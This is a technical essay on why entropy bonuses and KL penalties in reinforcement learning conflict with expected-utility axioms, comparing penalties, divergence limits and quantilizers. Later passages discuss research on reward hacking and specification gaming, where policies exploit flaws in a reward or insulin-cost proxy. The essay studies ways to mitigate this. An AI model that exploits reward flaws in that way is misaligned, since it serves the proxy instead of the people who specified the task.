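Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) study the problem in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*. In their simplest case, two of three actions lead to the same next state. An agent that maximizes the entropy of its actions goes to that state two-thirds of the time, while one that maximizes the entropy of the next state goes there half the time. For deterministic environments, they propose computing the bonus as if all actions with the same result were a single action. They tested this in a four-room maze with the goal at the top left and extra copies of the action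 "right". With ten copies of "right" and one each of the other three moves, a uniform policy would move right 77% of the time.

When chance affects the next state, that state's entropy has a second part, which comes from the environment. Baram and colleagues leave this part out of their bonus because including it would reward the agent for unpredictability it cannot control.

Duplicates also arise when an agent builds something in several steps. In *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that assembles molecules from fragments. One molecule can be built in two orders, and two others in only one order each. If all three are equally good, an agent with an entropy bonus makes the first 50% of the time and each of the others 25% of the time. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023) describes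 the general rule that the agent produces each object in proportion to its weight times the number of paths that lead to it. A molecule made of five different fragments that can be added in any order has 120 paths.

Deleu and colleagues correct this by dividing each object's weight among its paths. For the molecule with two paths, an even division lowers the reward of each path by β log 2, and all three molecules become equally likely. This has the same effect as sharing the reference probability between copies, and again the weight can be divided in any proportion.

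When actions are continuous, copies can't be counted, and the designer must decide what a uniform reference means. Suppose an agent sets the voltage of a heater between 0 and 1. A uniform reference over voltage assigns probability 1/2 to voltages below 0.5. The heater's power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so a uniform reference over power assigns those settings probability 1/4. Pitis calls the choice of reference measure an additional modeling input, which the axioms do not supply.

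### Ten paraphrases and one different reply

Pitis describes the same problem in language models. Suppose a model can give 11 equally valuable replies, where ten are paraphrases of one another and one has a different meaning. With an entropy bonus, the model gives each reply a probability of 1/11, so it expresses the shared meaning about 91% of the time and the other about 9%. This result follows from Luce's axiom of constant odds. Economists know the problem from an example in which a traveler choosing between a car and a bus becomes more likely to take a bus when half the buses are painted another color.

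The remedy that Pitis recommends is the nested logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. The designer sorts the replies into groups with similar meanings, and the agent uses a separate penalty weight within each group. For a group G with weight β₁ inside it, the group's value is

v(G) = β₁ log Σ exp(r(x)/β₁),

where the sum runs over the replies in G. The agent then picks a group with probability proportional to exp(v(G)/β₂), where β₂ is the weight between groups. If all the replies have the same reward, ten paraphrases make their group 10^(β₁/β₂) times as likely as a single reply.

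| β₁/β₂ | Chance of the paraphrased meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% |
| 0.5 | 76.0% |
| 0.1 | 55.7% |
| Close to 0 | 50% |

The entropy of the replies is the entropy of the meaning plus the average entropy of the wording given the meaning. An agent that weights the first part by β₂ and the second by β₁ chooses replies with exactly the probabilities of the nested model. The ordinary entropy bonus gives both parts the same weight.

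In fine-tuning, where the original model is the reference, the number of paraphrases has no effect. If the original model gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 50%, giving every reply the same reward leaves it at 50%. Duplicates can still distort the reward. Pitis cites a 2023 finding by Xu and colleagues that reward models can misrank replies when one category contains many near-duplicates. As far as Pitis knows, no one has developed nested methods for training language models. Such methods would need some way to decide which replies mean the same thing.

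### When J ranks outcome lotteries

J depends only on the outcome lottery if and only if no two policies produce the same lottery. Suppose two different policies do produce the same lottery. A half-half mixture of them also produces it, but because J is strictly concave, the mixture scores higher than the average of the two. The three policies therefore can't all have the same score, so J gives one lottery at least two scores. When every action has a deterministic outcome, the condition is that no two actions share an outcome.

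Unreliable actions can meet this condition too, but the scores then depend on how reliable they are. Suppose the agent has a uniform reference and two actions, each yielding its intended outcome 90% of the time. To get A with probability 90%, the agent must always choose the action intended for A, at a penalty of log 2 ≈ 0.693. With perfectly reliable actions, it could get the same lottery by randomizing 90/10, at a penalty of 0.368. J expresses a preference over outcomes themselves only in the simplest case, where each action is its own outcome.

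For a language model, this case requires treating each completion as an outcome, which is reasonable for single replies. A model that writes one token at a time can produce a given sequence of tokens in only one way, so the duplicate paths in the molecule example do not arise. The reader receives the text, and the reward model scores it. Developers also use the penalty partly to keep the writing fluent, so they care about wording as well as meaning. If each completion is an outcome, J defines a preference over outcome lotteries that violates independence.

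The view is less convincing when the reward depends only on what the text achieves. In mathematics, many correct solutions end in the same answer and earn the same reward. If the answer is the outcome, J can give different scores to policies with the same answer lottery. *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (2019) derives the related result that, when an agent makes a hidden high-level choice before it acts, the penalty on both stages is never smaller than the penalty on the actions alone. By the same argument, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers would incur a penalty for reasoning differently from the reference, even if its answers matched the reference exactly.

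This difference disappears at the optimum if the reward depends only on the answer. In that case, π\* keeps the original model's proportions among the solutions that lead to each answer, so the second term of the identity is zero. Maximizing J then gives the same answer frequencies as maximizing an objective defined on answers, even though the two objectives rank other policies differently. This equivalence fails if the reward model scores some wordings higher than others.

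The distinction matters more for tasks with many steps. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares a penalty on the agent's action probabilities with one on its occupancy measure, the distribution of the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there. The two penalties are equivalent for a model that gives a single reply. Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to diverge once developers trained models on longer conversations and tool use, as is now common.

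In one of their experiments, an agent controlled the insulin of simulated diabetes patients, with a reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its actions but left patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. With the best KL penalty on actions, the agent achieved a true reward of −73,400, no better than the reference policy's −72,600, while with the best KL penalty on occupancy it achieved −48,900. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which limits the divergence in outcomes to the total divergence in actions over all steps. That total can be large even when the divergence at each step is small, since 0.01 per step adds up to 10 over 1,000 steps.

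An outcome penalty still penalizes departures from the reference whether they are good or bad. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared three policies in each of four small simulated worlds: a safe reference, one that exploited a flaw in the reward, and one trained on the true reward. It then searched for an occupancy penalty weight that would rank the policy trained on the true reward highest. With a KL penalty, no weight did this in two of the worlds in any of ten runs. This test is stricter than the one Laidlaw and colleagues used, because a penalty could fail it and still lead training to another policy that improves on the reference.

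## A coin tossed by nature and a coin tossed by the agent

With an entropy bonus, the value of a coin toss depends on who tosses the coin. Suppose the agent in the running example receives an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty, still with β = 1. Every policy's score rises by log 2, so the agent ranks its policies as before. If nature tosses a fair coin and gives the agent A or B, the agent expects a reward of 0.5 and earns no bonus, because it chose nothing. If the agent picks A or B with probability 1/2 each, it expects the same reward of 0.5 and earns a bonus of log 2, for a total of 1.193. The two tosses have the same outcomes with the same probabilities, but their values differ by 0.693.

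Getting A for certain is worth 1, less than the agent's own toss, so the agent still seems to violate independence. But that argument also assumes reduction of compound lotteries, which treats all tosses with the same final probabilities as one lottery. Two authors keep both independence and an entropy term by not treating all such tosses as equivalent. Pitis applies independence only to nature's tosses. Rommeswinkel (2019), in *Procedural Mixture Spaces*, applies it to every toss but allows the tossing itself to have a value.

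### Chance nodes and choice nodes

Pitis works with Markov decision processes, the standard model of multi-step tasks. At each step, the agent is in a state s, picks an action a and receives a reward R(s, a). The environment then draws the next state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a). The points where the agent picks are called choice nodes, and the points where the environment draws are called chance nodes.

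At a chance node, the agent averages over what might happen, as independence requires. The value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a) Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′),

where V(s′) is the value of being in state s′ and γ is a discount factor on the future. At a choice node, the ordinary Bellman equation sets V(s) equal to the largest Q(s, a). The soft Bellman equation sets it to

V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β).

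(The β in Pitis's paper is the inverse of the β used here, so a large β there means a small bonus.) For a choice between A and B, the soft value is log(e + 1) ≈ 1.313. This is the highest total the agent can get, with an expected reward of 0.731 and an entropy bonus of 0.582.

Because V(s′) appears in the formula for Q, a bonus at a later step affects earlier choices. Suppose there is no discounting, one door leads to A, and another leads to a room with ten options that all pay nothing. The room is worth log 10 ≈ 2.303, so the agent picks the door to the room 78.6% of the time. If nature made the choice inside the room, the room would be worth 0.

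### The axioms

The axioms start from what Pitis calls a base prospect, which is a starting state and a plan that never randomizes. All the uncertainty in a base prospect comes from the environment.

1. Expected utility: the agent's preferences over nature's lotteries between base prospects satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including independence.
2. Dynamic consistency: if two plans begin with the same action, the agent ranks them by the average value of what follows.
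3. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their Q-values (Policy IIA), and the probability of an action depends only on how much value the node would lose without it (Value IIA).
4. Monotonicity: an action with a higher Q-value gets a higher probability, and raising a Q-value never lowers the value of the node.

The third axiom, Policy IIA, is about menus of actions, not mixtures of lotteries, despite its name. It is a version of Luce's axiom of constant odds. It rules out, for example, an agent that takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks one at random. If A is the best action, this agent favors A over B by 19 to 1 when only those two are available, and by 28 to 1 when a third, middling option is added.

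The first two axioms give the formula for Q when the agent follows a fixed plan afterwards. Pitis then assumes the formula still holds when the next state is a choice node. So if nature tosses a fair coin to decide whether the agent gets A or gets to choose between A and B, the toss is worth (1 + 1.313)/2 ≈ 1.157. Independence applies to this toss even though the value of the choice includes an entropy bonus.

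The new axiom, Value IIA, rules out valuing a choice node at the average of its Q-values. If all the options are equally good, removing one leaves the average unchanged, whether there were ten options or two. But the agent was picking the removed option 10% of the time with ten options and 50% of the time with two. Value IIA doesn't allow the same loss of value, here zero, to go with two different probabilities.

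Taking the average would also mean that adding an option can lower the value of a choice. A softmax agent with no bonus values A alone at 1 but the choice between A and B at 0.731, because it sometimes picks B. The ordinary Bellman equation avoids this problem and, apart from ties, satisfies Value IIA. But it fails monotonicity, because an agent that always takes the best action gives probability zero to both the second-best and the worst.

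### How the axioms lead to the entropy bonus

Pitis's theorem is that an agent with at least three actions and a discount factor below 1 satisfies all these conditions if and only if, for some β > 0, it follows the softmax policy and the soft Bellman equation. The policy comes first. Let ψ(d) be the odds between two actions whose Q-values differ by d. The odds of the first action over the third are the odds of the first over the second times those of the second over the third, so

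ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂).

ψ is increasing by monotonicity, and the only increasing functions with this property are exponentials. The odds are therefore exp(d/β) for some β > 0, which gives the softmax policy. This step is due to Luce.

The next step finds the value of a node. Let f(p) be the value the agent loses when it loses an action that it picks with probability p. Value IIA and monotonicity ensure that one function f works for every menu. With two options, the node is worth r(A) + f(π(B)), and also r(B) + f(π(A)). Setting these equal and using the softmax odds gives

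f(p) − f(1−p) = β log(p/(1−p)).

The function −β log(1−p) satisfies this equation, but so does the same function plus any h with h(p) = h(1−p). Showing that h is zero requires a third option.

Suppose the third option, C, has reward 0.5. The agent can build up the menu in two orders, and both must give the same total value.

| Order | First option | Gain from the second | Gain from the third | Total |
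|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.000 | 0.313 | 0.367 | 1.680 |
| A, C, B | 1.000 | 0.474 | 0.206 | 1.680 |

The totals agree when f(p) = −log(1−p). For general probabilities, the requirement is

f(π(B)/(1−π(C))) + f(π(C)) = f(π(C)/(1−π(B))) + f(π(B)).

The logarithms cancel, so h must satisfy the same equation. Suppose h has a positive maximum M at some probability p₀. Set π(C) = p₀ and π(B) = p₀(1−p₀). Both terms on the left are then h(p₀), so the left side is 2M. Neither term on the right can exceed M, so both equal M. One of them is h(p₀(1−p₀)), so h also equals M at p₀(1−p₀). Repeating the argument gives a sequence of probabilities that shrinks towards zero while h stays at M. This is impossible because h is continuous and h(0) = 0. The same reasoning rules out a negative minimum, so h is zero everywhere.

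The gains from adding options one at a time then sum to β log Σ exp(Q/β). This equals the expected Q-value under the softmax policy plus β times that policy's entropy, although entropy does not appear in any of the axioms.

Pitis shows that two other assumptions could replace Value IIA. One is that a small rise in an action's Q-value raises the node's value by that amount times the action's probability. The other is that the node's value has the additive form used by Fudenberg and colleagues, whose logit result then yields entropy.

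### Is the bonus the value of being able to choose?

Pitis interprets the entropy bonus as an option premium, the value of choosing an action rather than having someone else impose it. An agent that randomizes for itself can still change its mind, which could be useful if it learns something new.

But this ability cannot explain the size of the bonus when the rewards are known. If an agent plans to toss a fair coin between A and B, the most it can gain by changing its mind is 0.5, by taking A, but the bonus is 0.693. A smaller β would bring the bonus below 0.5, but the soft value of the choice between A and B is above 1 for every β, even though the agent can't get a reward above 1. The room with ten worthless options is a more extreme case.

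The interpretation works better if the agent learns of random shocks to the rewards just before it chooses. Suppose each reward receives a shock from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and scale β, and the agent sees both shocks before picking the option with the higher total. Its average total is exactly β log Σ exp(r/β), which is 1.313 in the example. The 1.193 is the average total for an agent that always picks the option with the larger shock. That agent picks A half the time, and the shock it receives averages log 2.

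However, that agent maximizes expected utility given the shocks it sees, and never tosses a coin. Its choices look random only to an observer who can't see the shocks. If it ignored the shocks and tossed a real coin, it would get 0.5. Pitis mentions that Gumbel noise might lead to a fuller justification, but notes that someone would still have to justify the noise and show how it carries over from one step to the next.

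Pitis acknowledges the theorem's limits. Value IIA is a strong assumption, and much of the result depends on it. The paper assumes that choice is valuable, and the axioms do not explain why. They do not determine β either. Doubling both β and every reward leaves the policy unchanged, so the axioms do not fix how many units of reward a fair coin toss should be worth. The theorem does show exactly what an agent must accept to have this bonus and no other.

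It is also unclear which tosses belong to the agent. Suppose a program picks A or B using a random number generator. If the designer treats the generator as part of the agent, the policy is random and earns a bonus of 0.693. If the designer includes the generator's output in the state, the policy is "A on heads, B on tails", which is deterministic in each state and earns no bonus. The program behaves the same way in both cases. In Pitis's framework, whether independence applies to the toss depends on how the designer describes the program.

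### Agents that make the same choices but dislike choosing

An agent's choices from a menu do not show whether it values having the menu. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, study agents that all follow the same softmax rule but differ in how they value larger menus. With β = 1, a menu of n options is worth

log Σ exp(r(x)) − κ log n,

where κ measures the agent's dislike of large menus. The second term is the same whichever option the agent picks, so it doesn't affect the choice from a given menu. For every κ, the agent picks A over B 73.1% of the time.

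| Menu | κ = 0 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| A and B | 1.313 | 0.967 | 0.620 |
| A and a copy of A | 1.693 | 1.347 | 1.000 |

At κ = 0 the agent has an entropy bonus and gains from every extra option. At κ = 1 it has a KL penalty with a uniform reference over the menu, so it gains nothing from a copy of A and would prefer not to have B available, perhaps because it might choose B by accident. An observer can distinguish these agents by letting them choose between menus or choose when to decide. Fudenberg and Strzalecki show that an agent with κ = 0 prefers to decide early, while one with κ ≥ 1 prefers to postpone decisions.

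Comparing the agent's choices with nature's weakens the case for reading the entropy bonus as the value of choice, at least for agents with a KL penalty. In a single choice among n options, the entropy bonus and the KL penalty with a uniform reference differ only by a constant, log n, but that constant matters when nature can make the choice instead. With the KL penalty, the agent's own fair coin is worth 0.5, the same as nature's. The agent would rather receive A from nature, which is worth 1, than choose between A and B, which is worth at most 0.620.

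### A coin toss between A and A

Rommeswinkel treats a lottery as a procedure, such as a spin of a roulette wheel followed by a prize. The usual reduction axiom then combines two rules, associativity and reducibility. Under associativity, the order of the tosses does not matter, so an agent can carry out a lottery over A, B and C by first separating A from the rest or by first separating C. Under reducibility, a toss between a lottery and itself is just that lottery. Rommeswinkel keeps associativity and drops reducibility.

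The proof that independence implies betweenness requires reducibility, because it replaces a toss between q and q with q. Without reducibility, an agent can satisfy independence and still prefer a mixture to both of its components.

The theorem concerns a ranking of procedures that is complete, transitive and continuous. Such a ranking satisfies independence if and only if some value function U represents it and, for a toss that gives a with probability μ and b otherwise,

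U(toss) = μʳ U(a) + (1−μ)ʳ U(b) + q Hᵣ(μ).

Here q is any number and r is positive. If r = 1, H₁ is the Shannon entropy of the toss, so U is expected utility plus a multiple of the entropy. If r is not 1, the agent distorts each probability by raising it to the power r, and the extra term is

Hᵣ(μ) = 1 − μʳ − (1−μ)ʳ.

The 2019 paper calls this second term a Rényi entropy. The later version, *Procedural Mixture Sets* (Rommeswinkel, 2025), identifies it as a Tsallis entropy and divides it by r − 1.

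With r = 1 and q = 1, the running example no longer violates independence.

| Procedure | Value with reducibility | Value without reducibility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| B | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fair coin between A and A | 1.000 | 1.693 |
| Fair coin between B and A | 1.193 | 1.193 |

Because A ranks above B, independence requires the toss between A and A to rank above the toss between B and A. With reducibility, the ranking is reversed because the toss between A and A has a value of 1 and the toss between B and A has a value of 1.193. Without reducibility, the value of the first toss is 1.693 and the second stays at 1.193, so the first ranks higher. Both tosses then have the same entropy, which cancels and leaves a difference of 0.5, half the difference between A and B.

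The proof resembles Pitis's. Independence and associativity together imply that the value of a toss is a sum with one term for each branch, and that each term is the branch's value times a weight, plus a number that depends only on the branch's probability. The product of the weights for two tosses in a row must equal the weight for a single toss with the combined probability, so the weight is a power of the probability. Building a three-way lottery in two orders then gives an equation for the rest of the toss's value, and the only solutions are multiples of the two entropies.

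If r = 2 and q = 1, the fair coin is worth 1 between A and A, 0.75 between B and A, and 0.5 between B and B. Tossing the coin therefore adds value to B but not to A. Rommeswinkel shows that r must equal 1 under one further axiom, which requires an extra toss between two copies of a branch to add the same value however good the branch is.

Dropping reducibility is natural for some rankings. For example, Rommeswinkel applies the same axioms to how long decisions take. A person choosing between two identical buses may spend time looking for a difference, so the decision takes longer than if there were only one bus. In the paper's illustrative figures, a forced choice takes 0.5 seconds and an even choice between two options takes 1.5 seconds. But an agent that prefers faster decisions should put a negative weight on the entropy of its choices, whereas an entropy bonus puts a positive weight on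 it.

A positive weight is hard to defend as a preference. With r = 1 and q = 1, each fair toss that leads to A on both heads and tails adds 0.693 to the value. Ten such tosses add 6.93, almost seven times the difference between A and B, and the total has no upper limit. The agent satisfies independence, but it would give up any finite prize for enough tosses that don't affect what it gets.

### The Allais gambles

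Rommeswinkel uses a negative weight for the Allais gambles, whose prizes are nothing, 100 million and 500 million. As an illustration, let the prizes' utilities be 0, 0.87 and 1, as before, and let q = −0.05 and r = 1.

| Pair | Gamble | Expected utility | Entropy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 million for certain | 0.870 | 0 | 0.870 |
| First | 10% chance of 500 million, 89% of 100 million, 1% of nothing | 0.874 | 0.380 | 0.855 |
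| Second | 11% chance of 100 million, 89% of nothing | 0.096 | 0.347 | 0.078 |
| Second | 10% chance of 500 million, 90% of nothing | 0.100 | 0.325 | 0.084 |

If the agent maximized only expected utility, it would take the chance of 500 million in both pairs. The entropy penalty produces the pattern Allais described by reversing the first choice, where one gamble has no entropy, but not the second, where the two gambles have similar entropies.

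The agent makes these choices without violating independence because a certain prize is a different procedure from a lottery that always pays that prize. Suppose a lottery with tickets numbered 1 to 100 pays 100 million for tickets 1 to 11 and also for tickets 12 to 100. It has two branches and an entropy of 0.347, so its value is 0.853, just below the risky gamble's 0.855. The agent would take a plain offer of 100 million over the gamble but turn down the same money when a draw that can't change the prize comes first. An experimenter could test this prediction by offering people the prize in both forms.

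With a positive weight, as in an entropy bonus, the agent can show the opposite pattern. At q = 1 it values the first pair at 0.870 and 1.254, and the second at 0.442 and 0.425, so it chooses the risky gamble in the first pair and the smaller prize in the second. The theorem applies to both kinds of agent, so it does not explain why anyone would value entropy.

### Independence for lotteries that do not overlap

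A policy is a list of probabilities, and averaging a policy with itself gives back the same policy, so reducibility follows from arithmetic. The designer of a KL-regularized agent can't drop it without replacing policies with procedures. Rommeswinkel has a second result for this case, which keeps the full reduction axiom and requires independence only when the shared component s has no outcome in common with the two lotteries being compared. The same entropy formula then holds for mixtures of lotteries that do not overlap.

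In the two-option example, the violation came from setting s = A, which overlaps with one of the lotteries. If s is instead a third option, C, with reward 0.5, the entropy bonus doesn't cause a violation. The fair mixture of A and C is worth 1.443 and the fair mixture of B and C is worth 0.943, which preserves the order of A and B.

The next table shows what the agent gives up under each approach, with an entropy bonus and β = 1.

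| Approach | Nature's fair coin between A and B | Agent's fair coin between A and B | Fair coin between A and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | 0.500 | 1.193 | 1.000 if nature tosses it, 1.693 if the agent chooses between two actions that yield A |
| Rommeswinkel, without reducibility | 1.193 | 1.193 | 1.693 |
| Rommeswinkel, with weaker independence | 1.193 | 1.193 | 1.000 |

Pitis's agent treats nature's lotteries as an expected-utility maximizer would, which matters for planning in an uncertain environment, but it gives up expected reward to randomize its own choices. Rommeswinkel's agent is indifferent between a coin tossed by nature and one it tosses itself, but without reducibility it gives up expected reward for tosses that cannot affect the outcome. The weaker independence axiom avoids this second problem, but it doesn't cover comparisons between overlapping lotteries, including the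 one that caused the violation.

### Non-uniform references

Pitis proves the theorem for the entropy bonus and only sketches how it might extend to a KL penalty. The odds in the policy axiom would need to depend on the reference probabilities as well as the Q-values. That change would give the KL-regularized policy directly, but it would not determine the value of a choice node.

If removing an option means rescaling the reference over those that remain, Value IIA fails. Without an option x, the node loses

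−β log(1−π\*(x)) + β log(1−π₀(x)),

which depends on the option's reference probability as well as on how often the agent picks it. For B in the running example this is 0.313 − 0.693 = −0.380, so losing B raises the node's value from 0.620 to 1.

The designer could instead keep the reference fixed and count β log π₀(x) as part of the value of x. The theorem then applies to these adjusted values, but the agent is penalized for departing from its reference even when it has made no choice. A is worth 0.307 even when nature imposes it, and nature's fair coin is worth −0.193.

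The same adjustment extends Rommeswinkel's theorem to non-uniform references, provided that each outcome keeps a fixed reference weight. The theorem does not allow a reference that depends on the toss, such as one that favors whichever branch comes first, because its axioms require that swapping a toss's branches not change its value. Rommeswinkel suggests that this requirement could be weakened but does not develop the idea.

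The weaker form of independence needs no such assumption. If π₁ and π₂ have no option in common, then

J(απ₁ + (1−α)π₂) = αJ(π₁) + (1−α)J(π₂) + βH(α),

where H(α) is the entropy of a toss with probabilities α and 1−α. This is the concavity gap at its largest, since seeing the option reveals how the toss came out. The last term does not depend on the lotteries, so mixing either of two lotteries with the same non-overlapping third one preserves their order.

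This holds for any reference that gives every option a positive probability. With reference probabilities of 10% for A, 60% for B and 30% for C, A for certain scores −1.303 and B for certain scores −0.511. Mixing each equally with C changes the scores to −0.310 and 0.086, so B still scores higher. A KL-regularized agent satisfies independence whenever the shared component contains only options that appear in neither of the other two lotteries.

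## A limit on divergence in place of a penalty

An agent can also randomize because it is not allowed to do what it would like best. Suppose a rule forbids it to give A more than a 73.1% chance. An agent that cares only about expected reward will then give A exactly a 73.1% chance, and its preferences satisfy independence.

### Three agents that choose A 73.1% of the time

In the running example, these three agents behave identically:

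- The penalized agent maximizes J with β = 1.
- The KL-limited agent maximizes expected reward, but its KL divergence from the reference may not exceed 0.111.
- The quantilizer maximizes expected reward, but it may not give any option more than 1/q times its reference probability. Here q = 0.684, so the cap on each option is 0.5/0.684 ≈ 0.731.

The KL-limited agent and the quantilizer would prefer to choose A for certain but aren't allowed to, whereas the penalized agent is allowed to but prefers not to. With two options and a uniform reference, both limits allow exactly the policies that give A a probability between 26.9% and 73.1%. These two agents rank policies by expected reward, which is linear in the probabilities, so they choose the highest allowed probability of A, 73.1%. An expected-utility maximizer never needs to randomize when every pure option is available, but these limits exclude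 both pure options.

### Why a limit and a penalty give the same policy

To maximize expected reward subject to KL(π‖π₀) ≤ δ, the standard method attaches a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the limit and maximizes

Σ π(x) r(x) + λ [δ − KL(π‖π₀)].

For a fixed λ, the term λδ is a constant, so maximizing this expression is the same as maximizing J with β = λ, and the maximizer is given by the exponential formula for π\*. It remains to find the λ at which the divergence of π\* equals δ. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the problem with a limit on divergence has a unique solution of this form, and that the limit determines the strength of the exponential factor.

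Conversely, a policy that is optimal under a penalty is also optimal under a limit equal to its own divergence. *Advanced Policies* (2020) gives a short argument for this. The penalized agent's best policy has a divergence of 0.111. If another policy with a divergence of at most 0.111 had a higher expected reward, it would also have a higher J, but the penalized agent's policy already maximizes J. So that policy also has the highest expected reward possible within a limit of 0.111.

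Every penalty weight therefore has a matching limit, but a limit has a matching positive weight only if it binds, that is, if it rules out what the agent would otherwise do. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves this for a related objective. In the example, A for certain has a divergence of log 2 ≈ 0.693, so a limit of 0.7 changes nothing and its multiplier is 0.

| KL limit | Probability of A | Matching β |
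|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 57.1% | 3.52 |
| 0.111 | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| 0.300 | 86.6% | 0.53 |
| 0.600 | 98.1% | 0.25 |
| 0.693 or more | 100% | 0 |

The multiplier β is the rate at which the best expected reward rises as the limit on divergence increases. At β = 1, increasing the limit from 0.111 to 0.121 raises the best expected reward by about 0.01.

A program can find the multiplier by minimizing a function of λ alone,

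g(λ) = λδ + λ log Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/λ).

With δ = 0.111, g is 0.772 at λ = 0.5, 0.731 at λ = 1 and 0.784 at λ = 2. The minimum is at λ = 1, where g equals the expected reward of the best policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) sets its penalty weight by minimizing g in this way, so its designers choose the limit on divergence and the program computes the weight.

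### Trust regions

Researchers in reinforcement learning call the set of policies within such a limit a trust region. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known method of this kind, TRPO. TRPO improves a policy in small updates, each using the previous policy as its reference.

The theory behind TRPO actually calls for a penalty. Schulman and colleagues prove that a new policy's true performance is at least an estimate based on the old policy's data, minus C times the largest KL divergence in any state. Maximizing that lower bound at each update ensures that performance never falls. The weight is

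C = 4εγ/(1−γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest amount by which any action's value differs from the average in its state. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600. A β that large would move A's probability in the running example from 50% to 50.0006%. TRPO uses a limit instead, because it allows much larger steps.

A trust region limits each update but not the total distance traveled. If the KL-limited agent in the example takes its latest policy as its new reference each time, its probability of choosing A goes from 50% to 73.1%, then 91.8%, then 100%. The randomness lasts only as long as the limit stands in the way. A penalized agent with β = 1 that updates its reference in the same way multiplies the odds of A by e each time, so it goes to 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3% and never reaches certainty. (TRPO puts the old policy first in the divergence. In that order, a limit of 0.111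 gives 72.3% after one update, and no update can reach 100%, because a pure option has infinite divergence.)

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) gives a practical reason for the limit, which is that it is hard to find one β that works across different problems, or even throughout one problem. The paper also tests a compromise that keeps the penalty but adjusts β to aim for a target divergence. After each update, the program halves β if the divergence is below two-thirds of the target and doubles β if it is above 1.5 times the target. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the compromise scored 0.74 at its best setting, while fixed β values of 1, 3 and 10 scored between 0.69 and 0.72. The choice of β therefore mattered less on these tasks than this argument suggests. A different method,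 which clips the probability ratio between the new and old policies, scored highest, at 0.82.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. In the usual definition, the agent sorts its options by reward, keeps the top fraction q of the reference's probability, and samples from what it kept. In the example, the top 68.4% contains all of A's 50% and 18.4 percentage points of B's. Dividing by 0.684 gives probabilities of 73.1% for A and 26.9% for B. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the definition formally, including the rule for an option that straddles the threshold, as B does here.

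The cap protects against errors in the reward. Suppose every option has a hidden cost, zero or more, that the reward leaves out. If no option is more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference, the expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference's. A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% therefore has at most ten times the reference's expected cost. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports Taylor's proof that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this guarantee. All the cost might fall on a single option, so the guarantee requires a cap on every option separately. An agent does best under those caps by giving each option as much probability as its cap allows, starting with the best, until none is left to assign.

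A KL limit gives much weaker protection because it restricts the average log-ratio rather than the largest ratio. Suppose an option has a reference probability of one in a million and the highest reward. A KL limit of 0.111 lets the agent choose it about 1.3% of the time, roughly 13,000 times as often as the reference does. The quantilizer with q = 0.684 can choose it at most 1.46 times in a million.

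Taylor's guarantee assumes that the hidden part of the reward can't be very good. Carey shows that if it can be very good but only moderately bad, either maximizing the stated reward or copying the reference has a better guarantee than quantilizing. If it has no bound in either direction, only copying the reference has a guarantee. In Carey's three simulated tasks, agents that maximized the stated reward all exploited its flaws, and the quantilizers outperformed them. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of human demonstrations in only one task.

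Including the reference in the objective is not enough to make an agent randomize. *When to use quantilization* notes that agents tend to settle on one fixed action when they score each action by a mix of its reward and its log-probability under the reference. For example, an agent could maximize the average of r(x) + β log π₀(x). This objective is J without its entropy term, so it is linear in the probabilities, and in the running example the agent always chooses A.

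### Two tests that separate the agents

One test is to offer A for certain to each agent. The experimenter lifts the limit on the KL-limited agent and the quantilizer for this one choice, but keeps the penalty on the penalized agent. The penalized agent declines because A for certain scores only 0.307, while its mixture scores 0.620. The other two accept because their expected reward rises from 0.731 to 1.

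The result depends on two conditions. First, the agent itself must choose A. If nature selects A and no penalty applies, the penalized agent also accepts the offer, since A is then worth 1. Second, the limit must restrict the menu and not be part of the agent's objective. A designer could write the limit into the objective as a penalty that is zero up to a divergence of 0.111 and infinite beyond it. An agent with that objective declines an offer of A for certain. It ranks the 73.1% mixture above both A and B, so it violates betweenness, although within the limit it makes the same choices as the KL-limited agent.

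A second test is to raise A's reward from 1 to 2. The penalized agent moves to 88.1%, and the other two stay at 73.1%. Since B's reward is 0, this doubles every reward. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities have no fixed scale, so doubling them can't affect an expected-utility maximizer's choice. For the penalized agent, doubling the rewards makes the penalty on each unit of divergence smaller relative to reward. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018) replaces its penalty with a limit because reward and KL divergence are on an arbitrary relative scale. *SPO* (2024) also uses a limit, because it is less sensitive in practice to the scale of the rewards.

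When option C is added, with reward 0.5, the KL-limited agent also behaves differently from the quantilizer. The reference is again uniform, and β, the KL limit and q are unchanged.

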